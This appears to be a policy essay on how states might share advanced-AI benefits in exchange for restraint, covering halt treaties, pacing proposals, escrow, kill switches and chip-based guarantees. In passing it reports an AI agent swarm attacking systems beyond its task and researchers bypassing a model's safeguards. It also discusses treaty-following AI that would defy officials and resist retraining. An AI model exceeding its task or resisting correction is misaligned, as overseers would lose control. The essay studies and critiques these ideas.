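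A joint institution might reduce dependence without adding a competitor. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative that could give countries legitimate access to advanced systems and help people whom private developers serve badly. It could also use its AI to repair weaknesses in vital infrastructure and give experts a head start in studying new threats. Requiring several governments to agree before the Collaborative cut off a member would prevent any one of them from doing so arbitrarily. Members' independence would still depend largely on whether the Collaborative owned its chips and models or borrowed them from American companies.

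### Would a major power accept limits?

A coalition may persuade smaller states to accept limits and still fail to restrain the most powerful ones. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, examined how governments have controlled military technologies. They think an approach they call NPT+ has the strongest precedent. Under NPT+, a few major powers keep the technology, agree on how to use it and stop it from spreading, while other countries receive economic help as compensation. For AI, that help could include monitored access to advanced models.

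NPT+ requires little of the major powers, and Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that those powers would accept much more. The researchers found no clear case in which major powers had restricted a powerful military technology without having a ready substitute. The United States, for example, still had nuclear weapons when it renounced biological ones in 1969. Advanced AI might have no substitute, because it could improve almost every kind of weapon, as well as intelligence, planning and research.

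Major powers have also never accepted inspections as intrusive as those the nuclear treaty imposes on other states. Inspecting AI is harder still where it involves cyber weapons. Inspectors can count shells without making them less effective, but a cyber weapon loses most of its value once an opponent knows about it.

This history weakens the case for simply offering China or the United States a larger payment, since money cannot replace a military capability. A deal may still be possible, because major powers have rarely faced a technology they feared might escape their control, and a state that took this danger seriously might accept limits for its own safety.

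Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider an international monopoly, in which a single body controls the most advanced AI and prevents anyone else from developing it. The idea goes back to the American Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, the basis for the failed Baruch Plan. Monitoring would be less invasive than under an agreement that let each country develop AI within limits, because inspectors would only need to check whether anyone outside the monopoly was building advanced AI, not whether each project was safe.

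Under a monopoly, countries would give up their own AI programmes for a share in a joint one, so they would not have to rely on a rival to send payments. But they would lose control over a technology that could decide their security, and whoever dominated the joint programme could still exclude them. The leading state would also have to give up its advantage at the start. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too early to say which of a monopoly, NPT+ or strict international verification is the most feasible. They add that one country could come to dominate AI without any agreement.

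### What the United States and China are doing with chips and models

For a few months in 2025, the United States had a policy somewhat like these plans. In January, the outgoing Biden administration issued its AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, most other countries faced caps and security conditions, and China remained largely shut out. The rule also restricted exports of the most advanced closed models. It made access depend on how a country behaved, but it did not promise recipients a share of AI's profits.

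The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) urged the administration to keep some form of tiers, treat partners such as India, Israel and Poland more generously, and use chips to strike deals with countries that could side with either Washington or Beijing. It warned that overly strict controls would cut American companies off from large markets.

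The administration has preferred individual deals and sales. It has promoted American AI packages abroad and, in 2025, agreed to large data-centre projects in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The think tank CNAS (2025) supported the Gulf projects as long as safeguards prevented the two countries from overtaking the United States in computing power. It also recommended giving other countries useful AI applications so that they would want less frontier computing of their own. This is close to exchanging AI benefits for restraint, except that the recipients would promise nothing and might not realize that restraint was the aim.

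Policy towards China has loosened too. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins says the export rules are meant to keep the chips China can buy a generation behind, and argues that they should instead keep America's total computing power ahead. Selling older chips preserves some of the leverage that Belfield describes, because China still can't buy the newest ones. But the United States is using that leverage to earn money and protect its lead, and has not asked China to accept safety limits in return.

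China mainly shares downloadable models, and O'Keefe expected Chinese help to come with fewer conditions than the coalition's. A country that refused to join, or that the coalition expelled, could still run a Chinese model on whatever chips it had. The coalition would then have to offer something noticeably better than a free download, or persuade China to attach the same conditions. China is also trying to build its own chip industry, and O'Keefe thought success would seriously weaken the coalition unless China joined.

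The United States and China both support sharing in principle. In February 2026 they were among 86 countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which calls for equitable access to AI (The National, 2026). But their export policies give each a reason to undercut the other's conditions. If Washington made chip sales depend on strict safety rules, buyers could turn to Beijing, and American companies would press Washington to relax the rules.

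## Benefit sharing in proposals to halt or slow superintelligence

Plans such as Chips for Peace would regulate advanced AI, while other proposals would stop or slow its development everywhere, including in the United States and China. These other proposals aim to delay superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at every mental task, until developers know how to control it.

### When the leading states hold back too

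If the leading states give up advanced AI too, their lead in growth over other states is smaller, so there is less to compensate and less money to pay with. In the first section's example, the payer's output starts at 100, and the recipient's starts at 10 and grows by 2% a year. A payer that grows by 20% a year owes about 50 in the tenth year. If the payer instead stops at today's AI, which raises its growth to only 3.5%, it owes about 1.9. Its extra output from AI that year also falls, from nearly 500 to about 19, so the payment is a tenth of the gain in both cases.

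A halt also makes a promise to share AI gains easier to believe, because the party making it would barely widen its lead and the recipient would keep more of its leverage.

However, no payment could cover the larger loss. If more advanced AI would have brought every country 20% growth, they would all give up most of their potential income, and nobody would have the money to replace it. In return, each state would mainly get the other states' restraint. A halt that includes the leading AI states would remove much of the danger of accidents abroad, which matters a great deal to governments that fear superintelligence but very little to others. A small state would also get most of this protection without joining. Supporters of a halt therefore need some other way to bring in governments that doubt the danger or hope to benefit from other states' restraint.

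### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. The draft agreement could halt development for decades. The team estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up.

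Members would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, slightly below the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model when the proposal was written. Runs above 10^22 operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored data centre. Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

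Much of today's AI would remain legal. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that already exceeded the training limit in mid-2025, but they could not retrain them on a large scale. The agreement's technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Companies could keep owning their chips.

The preamble commits members to "seeking to preserve access to the benefits of artificial intelligence systems". The main benefit in the articles is permission to own large numbers of AI chips. Sales of chips between members would have "a presumption of approval", and sales to non-members "a presumption of denial". Sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China, which would consider whether the buyer might leave the agreement and keep the machines.

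Scher and colleagues describe the ability to make and own chips "without a protective response from other states" as an incentive to join. Protective responses begin with sanctions and could extend to cyberattacks and the seizure or disabling of hardware. Part of the reward for joining is therefore that other members will not interfere with a country's data centres.

A later post by a member of the team describes more generous terms. MIRI proposes that members get access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and that richer members give poorer ones technical help and pay part of their costs. The United States and China would do much of the monitoring early on, when it costs the most. The post sets no amounts or deadlines for this help.

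Countries outside the agreement would lose chips and face bans on their AI services. Members could also restrict these countries' supply of raw materials, impose sanctions and sabotage prohibited projects. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, unless members decided to stop this.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) has a companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft treaty's training limits and preamble on benefits are nearly the same, but it would distribute power and costs differently.

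| | Scher and colleagues' agreement | The book's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | The United States and China at first, each with a veto | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected from around the world |
| Who allows exceptions for safe AI | The technical body, unless a council member vetoes it | Two-thirds of the council, for uses the agency's head considers safe |
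| Who pays for the regular budget | Council members | All members, on a scale based on UN dues |
| Money for members' own use of AI | None in the budget rules | Voluntary contributions, which can support "beneficial uses of safe AI" |

Poorer countries would have more influence under the book's treaty, but would also pay part of the cost. The ten elected members could together approve a new medical use of AI without the support of any of the five permanent members. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could block it. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring the consent of fewer states lets the agreement adapt quickly. This arrangement also gives the two largest AI powers control over which uses stay legal, and either could block a use that threatened its own companies.

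Neither text has a separate article on sharing benefits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both cite as a precedent, does have one, Article IV, although recipients have not been able to enforce it.

### One joint project

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that a single international project develop advanced AI while its members ban all other work on it. The paper suggests the same limit of 10^24 operations for everyone else. Sharing is central to the plan, "with benefits distributed equitably among signatories", and the paper calls open membership "a core incentive for states".

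They expect the sharing to begin with science. MAGIC would first build narrow systems for problems such as finding new medicines, then release the results after checking that they were safe. Giving a discovery to one more country costs almost nothing, so members would have little reason to argue over dividing it. But that low cost also makes discoveries a weak reward for restraint, as it does with open models, and few governments would want to be seen withholding a cure for cancer.

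If the project later built general-purpose systems that it could control, the gains would include profits and be harder to divide. Hausenloy and colleagues call for a mechanism to distribute these gains equitably, but countries could reasonably disagree about what that means. Suppose every country joined and there was $1 trillion a year to share. If they divided it by population, India would get roughly $180 billion and the United States about $40 billion. If they divided it by the size of each economy, the United States would get about $250 billion and India less than $40 billion. Americans could argue that they had given up the most promising AI industry, and Indians could argue that they had more people in need.

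The profits might also take decades to arrive. MAGIC would first have to match existing models with systems it could prove safe, and would stop whenever it failed. Its members would give up their own projects immediately in return for a share of an industry that might never exist. Developing countries bargained over seabed mining in 1982 on similar terms.

As with the international monopoly that Emery-Xu and colleagues considered, members would not depend on a rival for payments, but the project's host could seize the laboratory. To reduce that risk, the authors suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, and allies could also share control over the data centres. The ban would be open to many countries, but far fewer people would have access to the most sensitive research, so most members could not easily check what the project had achieved or whether they were getting their share.

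Countries that stayed out, or joined and broke the rules, would face export controls on chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether governments would agree to the ban.

### Sharing the ability to build AI

AI 2040's *Plan A* would give other countries the technology itself. It is a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who offer it mainly as a recommendation. In it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Developers make all their AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

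The deal also relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", a name that recalls the Cold War doctrine under which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself. A country that tried to race ahead on AI could lose the data centres it needed to win.

Members would receive what a central project produced under MAGIC, whereas Plan A would let them produce it themselves. This difference matters because producing it themselves would help them keep their power, which cash cannot easily replace. If a smaller country's companies caught up at the start and its economy then grew as fast as the leader's, its relative position would not worsen and it would need no payment.

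An agreement to share technology can also last longer than one to pay cash, because the recipient can still race if the other side breaks the agreement. But research papers are of little use to a country without chips, electricity or engineers. Even if dozens of companies caught up, most countries would still not have one of their own. Those countries would need some of the help that the proposed UN fund is meant to provide.

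The three plans treat research differently. Scher and colleagues would ban the most dangerous research because better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that needed 10,000 chips would need about 40 five years later, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller clusters. MAGIC would keep its research secret and check it before sharing it, even with members' scientists. Plan A would publish everything so that each country could see what the others were doing and enforce limits, but a government outside the deal might read the research too.

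The AI Futures Project's supplements to the scenario cover the plan's economics and how the deal might decline. The earlier cases suggest several ways this could happen. The deal would have to survive at least two American presidential elections before 2040, whereas the United States left the Iran nuclear deal after less than three years. The threat to destroy data centres would weaken if one side hid some of its chips or learned to defend its data centres. If the deal collapsed, many developers would be close to the frontier at once, which often makes a race more dangerous in the models discussed earlier.

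Plan A therefore protects recipients better than a promise of money, but depends more on everyone being able to detect cheating. It accepts a larger number of capable developers on the view that the alternative is a secret race that would end in extinction or leave a few people with enormous power.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing AI progress without halting it. He gave two main reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of AI agents in an incident involving OpenAI had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. He thought even an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

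Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, and companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". He wrote that pacing could give developers time without sacrificing the United States' lead.

In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He summarized the international part as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, he said in early December that a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined,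 but he doubted that it would last.

Amodei's outline of the plan offers other states no money, chips or access to models in return for slowing down. They would get a safer American industry, and perhaps help preventing accidents. This is consistent with the wider position of his company, Anthropic, which argued in a 2026 paper on AI leadership that democracies should keep their lead in computing and avoid making it easier for China's government to catch up.

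The plan asks for little restraint either. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the voluntary wait is absurdly short. He compares it to slowing slightly while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. He assumes that AI might need six more generations to become extremely dangerous. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the time Amodei wants.

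China's larger loss from joining would be its chance to catch up. If it is about six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, a one-year American slowdown would let it draw level unless it slowed too. If it did slow, it would stay behind, and export controls would make it harder to catch up later. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares older discoveries to persuade the laggard not to compete, whereas Amodei asks the laggard to slow down while the leader continues to withhold technology.

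Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. In a letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser doubts that China would negotiate after Amodei called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger".

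Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports rules to restrain the industry but questions who should set the pace, noting that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. A foreign government could be equally suspicious of a slowdown designed to preserve an American lead.

Supporters reply that the United States has other ways to restrain China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He also backs Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, the three bills Amodei supports for dealing with China. If those measures kept China far enough behind, the United States could slow down without China's consent and would not need to offer benefits to get it. The argument is weaker if China can make its own chips or match American models with fewer chips.

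In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House also took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But within a week President Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). He instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies.

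### Pressure and payment

The plans for a halt describe what outsiders would lose in much more detail than what members would gain. A fair objection is that they rely mainly on pressure. A government that joins to avoid losing its chips has not really agreed to hold back in return for benefits, and it may leave once it can make its own chips.

MIRI proposes that coalition members offer benefits first and turn to sanctions if those fail. Most countries with many advanced chips depend on trade with the United States or China, so both have a lot to offer. Scher and colleagues also expect governments to join out of fear for their own survival once they understand the risk. They do not assume that a few holdouts would be harmless, because a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. If the coalition could only offer benefits, it would have no way to respond to a government that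 refused them all.

This is a good reason to have penalties, but their record is poor by the standard that Scher and colleagues set. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how to treat countries that seek a forbidden technology. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, and the attacks on Iran left inspectors unable to account for its uranium. A halt that failed even once could be fatal if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes.

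The team's best reply is that the chip supply chain is so narrow that a country cut off from it could not keep its data centres up to date. But MIRI concedes that many years of research outside the coalition could cancel out the coalition's advantage in computing.

These plans could rely more on payment than they do. If the payer grew by only 3.5% a year, compensating a state one tenth its size would take about 1.4% of the payer's output in the tenth year, or twice the UN's aid target. Members that stood to lose payments would also have a reason to report cheating and to stay in the agreement if the United States and China fell out. Payment would be less likely to persuade a large country that wanted superintelligence for military power.

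The hardest question about payment is how to divide the gains after a halt ends. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions after years of successful AI safety work, once a globally monitored development project existed. Governments might also want solutions to unemployment and concentrated power first. Scher and colleagues do not say how countries would then divide the gains. Countries with chip factories and experienced engineers could resume fastest, and a country that had kept its promise for twenty years without building an industry would have little leverage over them. In contrast, MAGIC's members would have a claim on a joint project, and under Plan A many countries would already have companies at the frontier.

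## Ways to keep a much stronger payer to its promise

A payer has the least reason to keep its promise once AI has made it far stronger than the recipient. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest examine the closely related problem of how the United States, if it alone had overwhelmingly powerful AI, could convince rivals that it would not use that AI to threaten their survival. Without such reassurance, a rival might start a war while it could still stop the United States. Patell and Guest call this policy restraint, but reassurance is a better word because the United States would still build the AI.

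The paper is about promises not to attack, so applying it to promises to pay extends it. A state can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, but to keep a promise to pay, it has to hand over money every year. The temptation to stop paying is easier to measure, though, because a payer that breaks its promise saves the money it owed, while nobody knows how much a state could gain by dominating the world.

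### Today's penalties and tomorrow's government

One of the two obstacles Patell and Guest describe is the power shift problem, in which a penalty that looks large today becomes trivial once the payer has grown. In the first section's ten-year example, the payer's output starts at 100 and grows by 20% a year. A penalty of 20 would be a fifth of its output at the start. By the tenth year the payer would owe about 50 a year, so it could stop paying, accept the penalty and come out ahead within months.

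Damage to its reputation would also matter less to a much stronger state. Other countries usually punish a broken promise by refusing later deals, but a state that had become much stronger than them might not need those deals. Its voters might not mind a broken promise to foreigners, especially one that saved them money.

The other obstacle is that intentions change, which is called the type shift problem. An election can replace a government that meant to pay, as happened with the Iran nuclear deal, and the same leaders may want different things once they have more power. A leader's past conduct is a poor guide to what they would do then, because no leader has ever held so much power.

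### Four kinds of cost

A state can make its promise more credible by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of cost, based on when the state bears the cost and whether keeping the promise changes that cost. The examples in the table apply their categories to payments.

| Kind of cost | When the payer bears it | Example for a promise to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Building an expensive agency to distribute the money |
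| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Running that agency for decades |
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks the promise | Losing its reputation after a public pledge |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | A deposit that it forfeits if it stops paying |

Sunk and installment costs don't show that a payer is honest, because a dishonest payer would bear them too. Let m be the cost, c what the payer would lose if the other state did not believe it and joined the race, and V what the payer would save by breaking its promise later. An honest payer accepts a sunk cost if m is less than c. A dishonest payer then accepts it too, because ending up with V − m is better than losing c. The dishonest payer has more to gain from being believed, so the other state can't infer a payer's intentions from its willingness to spend money.

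A cost that falls only on a payer that breaks its promise can work without revealing who is honest. If this cost, m, is at least as large as V, even a dishonest payer does better by paying. Public pledges impose such a cost on a government, but the loss of reputation is probably too small. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs, because a deposit can in principle be as large as the temptation to break the promise.

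### Assets in escrow

In escrow, a third party holds assets and returns them only if their owner keeps an agreement. If the payer broke its promise to pay, the third party could give the assets to the recipient, which would then have some income while it built its own AI industry.

Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could increase as the American economy grows, so that it does not become trivial. In the ten-year example, growing at the same rate as the economy would not be enough. Suppose the deposit always had to cover that year's payment and the next four, with later payments discounted at 20% a year. It would start at about 22 and reach about 264 in the tenth year, growing twelvefold while the payer's economy grew fivefold, because the recipient's compensation takes up a rising share of the payer's output. By then the payer would have more than two fifths of a year's output tied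 up abroad. Another suggestion is to deposit things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

The parties would also have to decide when the payer gets its deposit back. If the agreement sets a date, the payer can stop paying as soon as it has the deposit back. A late date would still give the recipient time to catch up or negotiate something better.

A payer with overwhelming power might take back the assets it deposited in a third country. But it would have to attack that country to avoid the penalty for a missed payment, and the holder could threaten to destroy the assets at the first sign of a violation. Even a large loss may not deter a determined government. Russia kept much of its foreign reserves in Western institutions, and Western governments froze about $300 billion of them after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but this did not end the war. However,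 those reserves were not an agreed deposit, and Russia may not have expected to lose them.

### The payer's chips on foreign soil

Using AI chips as the deposit could solve the problem of when to return it. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet, so it would never need them back. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

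In *Cut Off*, the Carnegie fellow Anton Leicht proposes a commercial way to keep the stronger side to its promise. Allied countries would offer American companies cheap electricity for data centres in return for a contractual right to frontier AI. A company that broke its contract would have an expensive data centre with no electricity to run it. The US government would anger technology companies at home if it ordered them to break their contracts.

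Hosts would need a large share of the payer's chips to have much leverage. If the payer's computing power doubled every year, losing a tenth of it would set the payer back by less than two months, and losing half would set it back by a year. The payer could also keep its most important work at home and let the chips abroad go out of date. It has a legitimate reason to keep that work at home, since Leicht notes that a poorly protected data centre abroad makes it easier to steal a model.

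### Foreign shares in AI companies

Recipients could own part of the companies that profit from AI. In a 2026 plan, Forethought suggests that middle powers invest billions or even trillions of dollars in leading AI companies once those companies go public, in return for guaranteed access to their models. Dividends would rise with profits, and no parliament would have to approve them each year. If investors came to expect enormous profits, the share price would rise early, and the recipient could sell some of its shares before the payer became dominant.

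Large-scale foreign ownership is possible. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. But a state would need a far bigger stake to replace the income it loses by holding back. In the ten-year example, the small state needed 8% of the payer's output. If AI companies' profits came to 10% of that output, the state would have to own 80% of those companies.

The shares would also remain subject to the payer's laws, so its government could tax the profits, freeze foreigners' dividends or nationalize the companies. Harming foreign shareholders would make it harder to raise money abroad. That matters a great deal while the companies are still borrowing to build data centres, but much less once the country no longer needs foreign capital.

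### AI built to honour treaties

Developers write documents, called model specifications, that set out how an AI system should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to the specifications of American systems. They compare this with treaty-following AI, which would act in line with a country's treaties even if an official asked it not to. A government that relied on such AI would have trouble finding systems that would help it break its promises.

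Using an AI system to keep a state to its promise works better for a promise not to attack than for a promise to pay. The system can prevent an attack by refusing to take part, but a refusal does not send anyone money. To make the payments, the system would need control of the funds, and it would have to judge whether the recipient was still holding back from AI, which the two governments might dispute.

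Developers cannot yet make AI reliably refuse requests, and anyone who holds a copy of a model can often remove its refusals cheaply. Foreign inspectors would therefore have to check that nobody had altered the systems they knew about and that no secret ones existed. The payer could also use a treaty-following system to build a successor that ignored treaties. Patell and Guest consider having each system refuse to help build any successor that lacks the same commitment, but warn that this could prevent people from correcting a faulty AI and could permanently lock in badly chosen rules.

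Forethought reaches a similar conclusion about superintelligence that refuses to crush weaker countries. The promise would be binding only if the American government could not retrain the AI, replace it or destroy its data centres, which would in effect permanently hand military and political power to a machine. Checking such an arrangement would be like predicting the winner of a civil war.

### Chips that enforce sharing

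Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe giving each AI chip a second, tamper-resistant processor that could confirm what the chip was doing and block computations that broke agreed rules. For example, it could prevent a newly trained model from running until the developer had shared it with certain other countries. This rule would be hard to enforce without a trusted third party to hold the model during the exchange, so Aarne and Petrie think states would more likely enforce sharing by other means and perhaps charge a market price.

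The same chips could make sharing more durable. The developer would send the model to protected chips in the recipient's country, where the recipient could use it privately. The recipient could not copy the model or remove its safeguards, and the developer could not take it back. This would avoid the main drawbacks of both online access and downloadable models. But if the developer stopped sharing, the recipient would be left with an ageing model, and a country without protected chips would get nothing.

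States could also bind themselves for longer by requiring all or most of them to approve any change to the rules on the chips. A country with its own chip factories could still leave by making chips without the second processor, but that would take time and give the others a chance to react.

Rivals would have to trust the hardware completely. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors take apart perhaps one chip in a thousand, chosen at random. If someone slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. Sampling might catch a large conspiracy, but stealing a shared model could require only one altered chip. The technology may also need several years of development.

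A leading state would give up much of its advantage by sharing its best models, so it would prefer to promise only to leave other countries alone. Aarne and Petrie warn that states that accept this promise may be hopelessly behind when an unexpected new technology threatens them. These states may do better to demand a share while they still have economic and military leverage.

### Forethought's plan for middle powers

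Forethought also wants middle powers to bargain early. Under its plan, democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the countries of Europe, would keep supplying the United States with chips and the machines that make them. In return, they would get access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. Forethought does not ask these countries to hold back from AI, but it advises them against trying to build frontier models, because catching up would be very hard.

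The middle powers' leverage would come from threatening to sell their chips and equipment to China if Washington refused them access and Beijing offered it. Forethought admits that this is far outside current political debate. The threat would be strongest while the United States and China were close, since a modest shift in supplies could then decide the race. It would be weak if the United States was already far ahead or had built its own factories. The countries would also have to act together, because the United States could offer one of them a better deal for leaving the group.

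For the later period, Forethought suggests that middle powers demand "kill switches" on American data centres, which would let them destroy the centres if the United States withdrew access. The idea comes from the AI Futures Project, whose Plan A relies on a similar mutual threat. In Stafford and Trager's model, cash payments fail because the laggard loses its threat to race as it falls behind. A kill switch would give the laggard a threat that did not depend on catching up.

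Patell and Guest describe an automatic penalty, in which evidence of an American attack would lock or disable American assets such as military data centres. They cite as a precedent the Iran nuclear deal, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. That penalty was aimed at Iran, and the United States faced nothing comparable when it left the deal. A missed payment would be easier to prove than a covert attack, but the payer could still claim that the recipient had secretly broken the agreement first. An automatic system would need a way to settle that dispute before imposing the penalty.

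A kill switch under human control has a different weakness. Destroying an ally's data centres would be close to an act of war, and few governments would risk that over a late payment, especially against a nuclear power. The payer might guess this and gradually stop paying.

Forethought hopes that commercial interests will help too, because companies want more customers and would lose money by cutting off countries that use a lot of AI. Leicht is less confident. Running frontier AI takes scarce chips, so a company that serves a new country may have less capacity for existing customers. He expects American firms to get priority, and the US government to use access as a bargaining tool in unrelated disputes.

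### How allies lost access to Mythos

The history of one American model in 2026 offers some evidence on whether allies can rely on access. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company gave it to selected companies and agencies so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. By 1 June Anthropic had agreed to include ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

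On 9 June Anthropic released a new version, Mythos 5, to trusted partners. It also released Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, to the public. Three days later the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including its foreign employees. The order gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone.

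The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company's tests showed that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws.

Some early users, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to an older preview of Mythos, while ENISA lost access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). The government let a group of American organizations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit.

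In late June the EU and several of its members joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI, even though the United States was restricting their access to the best models. The United States wanted their cooperation, and Forethought recommends making such cooperation conditional on access, but they did not.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) presumed in early July that the EU would regain access to Mythos. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that the agency, ENISA, had to wait until September. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. Britain's AI Security Institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, although comparable American organizations did, according to a Financial Times report that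 The Next Web summarizes in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The company gave no public explanation. The institute had tested an earlier version of Mythos in April and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before that model's release, so this may have been a one-off decision rather than a new policy.

The allies had not given up AI in return for Mythos, so the United States did not break a bargain of that kind. Its stated reason was security, and most users had Fable 5 back within three weeks. The episode is still discouraging for any plan that compensates recipients with access. One letter cut off every foreign user the same day, and the allies had no agreed way to appeal. The order affected a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so wide use did not prevent the ban, though it may have helped to end it quickly. The German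 Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 American and allied security experts called for the government to lift the ban.

Some European politicians concluded that Europe needs its own AI. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control (Fortune, 2026). According to Reed, Leicht thinks a group of allied democracies could build frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. The spending each year would be roughly 0.4% of the combined yearly output of the EU, Japan, Britain and Canada. Building these models would also mean that the countries no longer hold back from advanced AI.

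### Would a very rich payer share anyway?

Optimists think a payer might share without much outside pressure, because it would give up little by sharing. Forethought applies this argument to a promise to respect other countries' sovereignty. The United States could still become as rich as it liked, and would lose only the option of seizing control of other nations, which it does not particularly want. In return, other countries would trade with it and leave its data centres alone.

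The engineer Eric Drexler made a broader argument in a 2018 talk about a future he called Paretotopian, after the economic term "Pareto improvement", a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off. He argued that extra wealth matters less to people the more they already have. If AI hugely increases the world's resources, each party will therefore gain much more from the growth than from taking a larger share of it, so even selfish parties should prefer sharing to a risky fight.

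Economists often assume that every doubling of income adds the same amount to a country's wellbeing. On that assumption, a country that becomes a thousand times richer gains about ten doublings, and giving away half its income loses it one of them. It should therefore give up that half rather than fight to keep it if fighting carries more than about a one in ten chance of losing all its gains.

In the ten-year example, the payer's income doubles about 2.6 times. Fully compensating the small state costs the payer only about an eighth of a doubling, while the small state gains more than two doublings. On these numbers, a payer with even a little goodwill might seem likely to pay.

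The argument works best while a fight could still ruin everyone's gains. A payer that has already won and faces no danger would lose nothing by keeping the money. Getting richer does not necessarily make the payment easier. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, giving up 8% of income hurts as much at any level of wealth, and only a fixed sum becomes easier to afford. Giving up a constant share would become easier only if wellbeing leveled off faster than that. Governments also want power over rivals, and wealth does not satisfy that desire in the same way.

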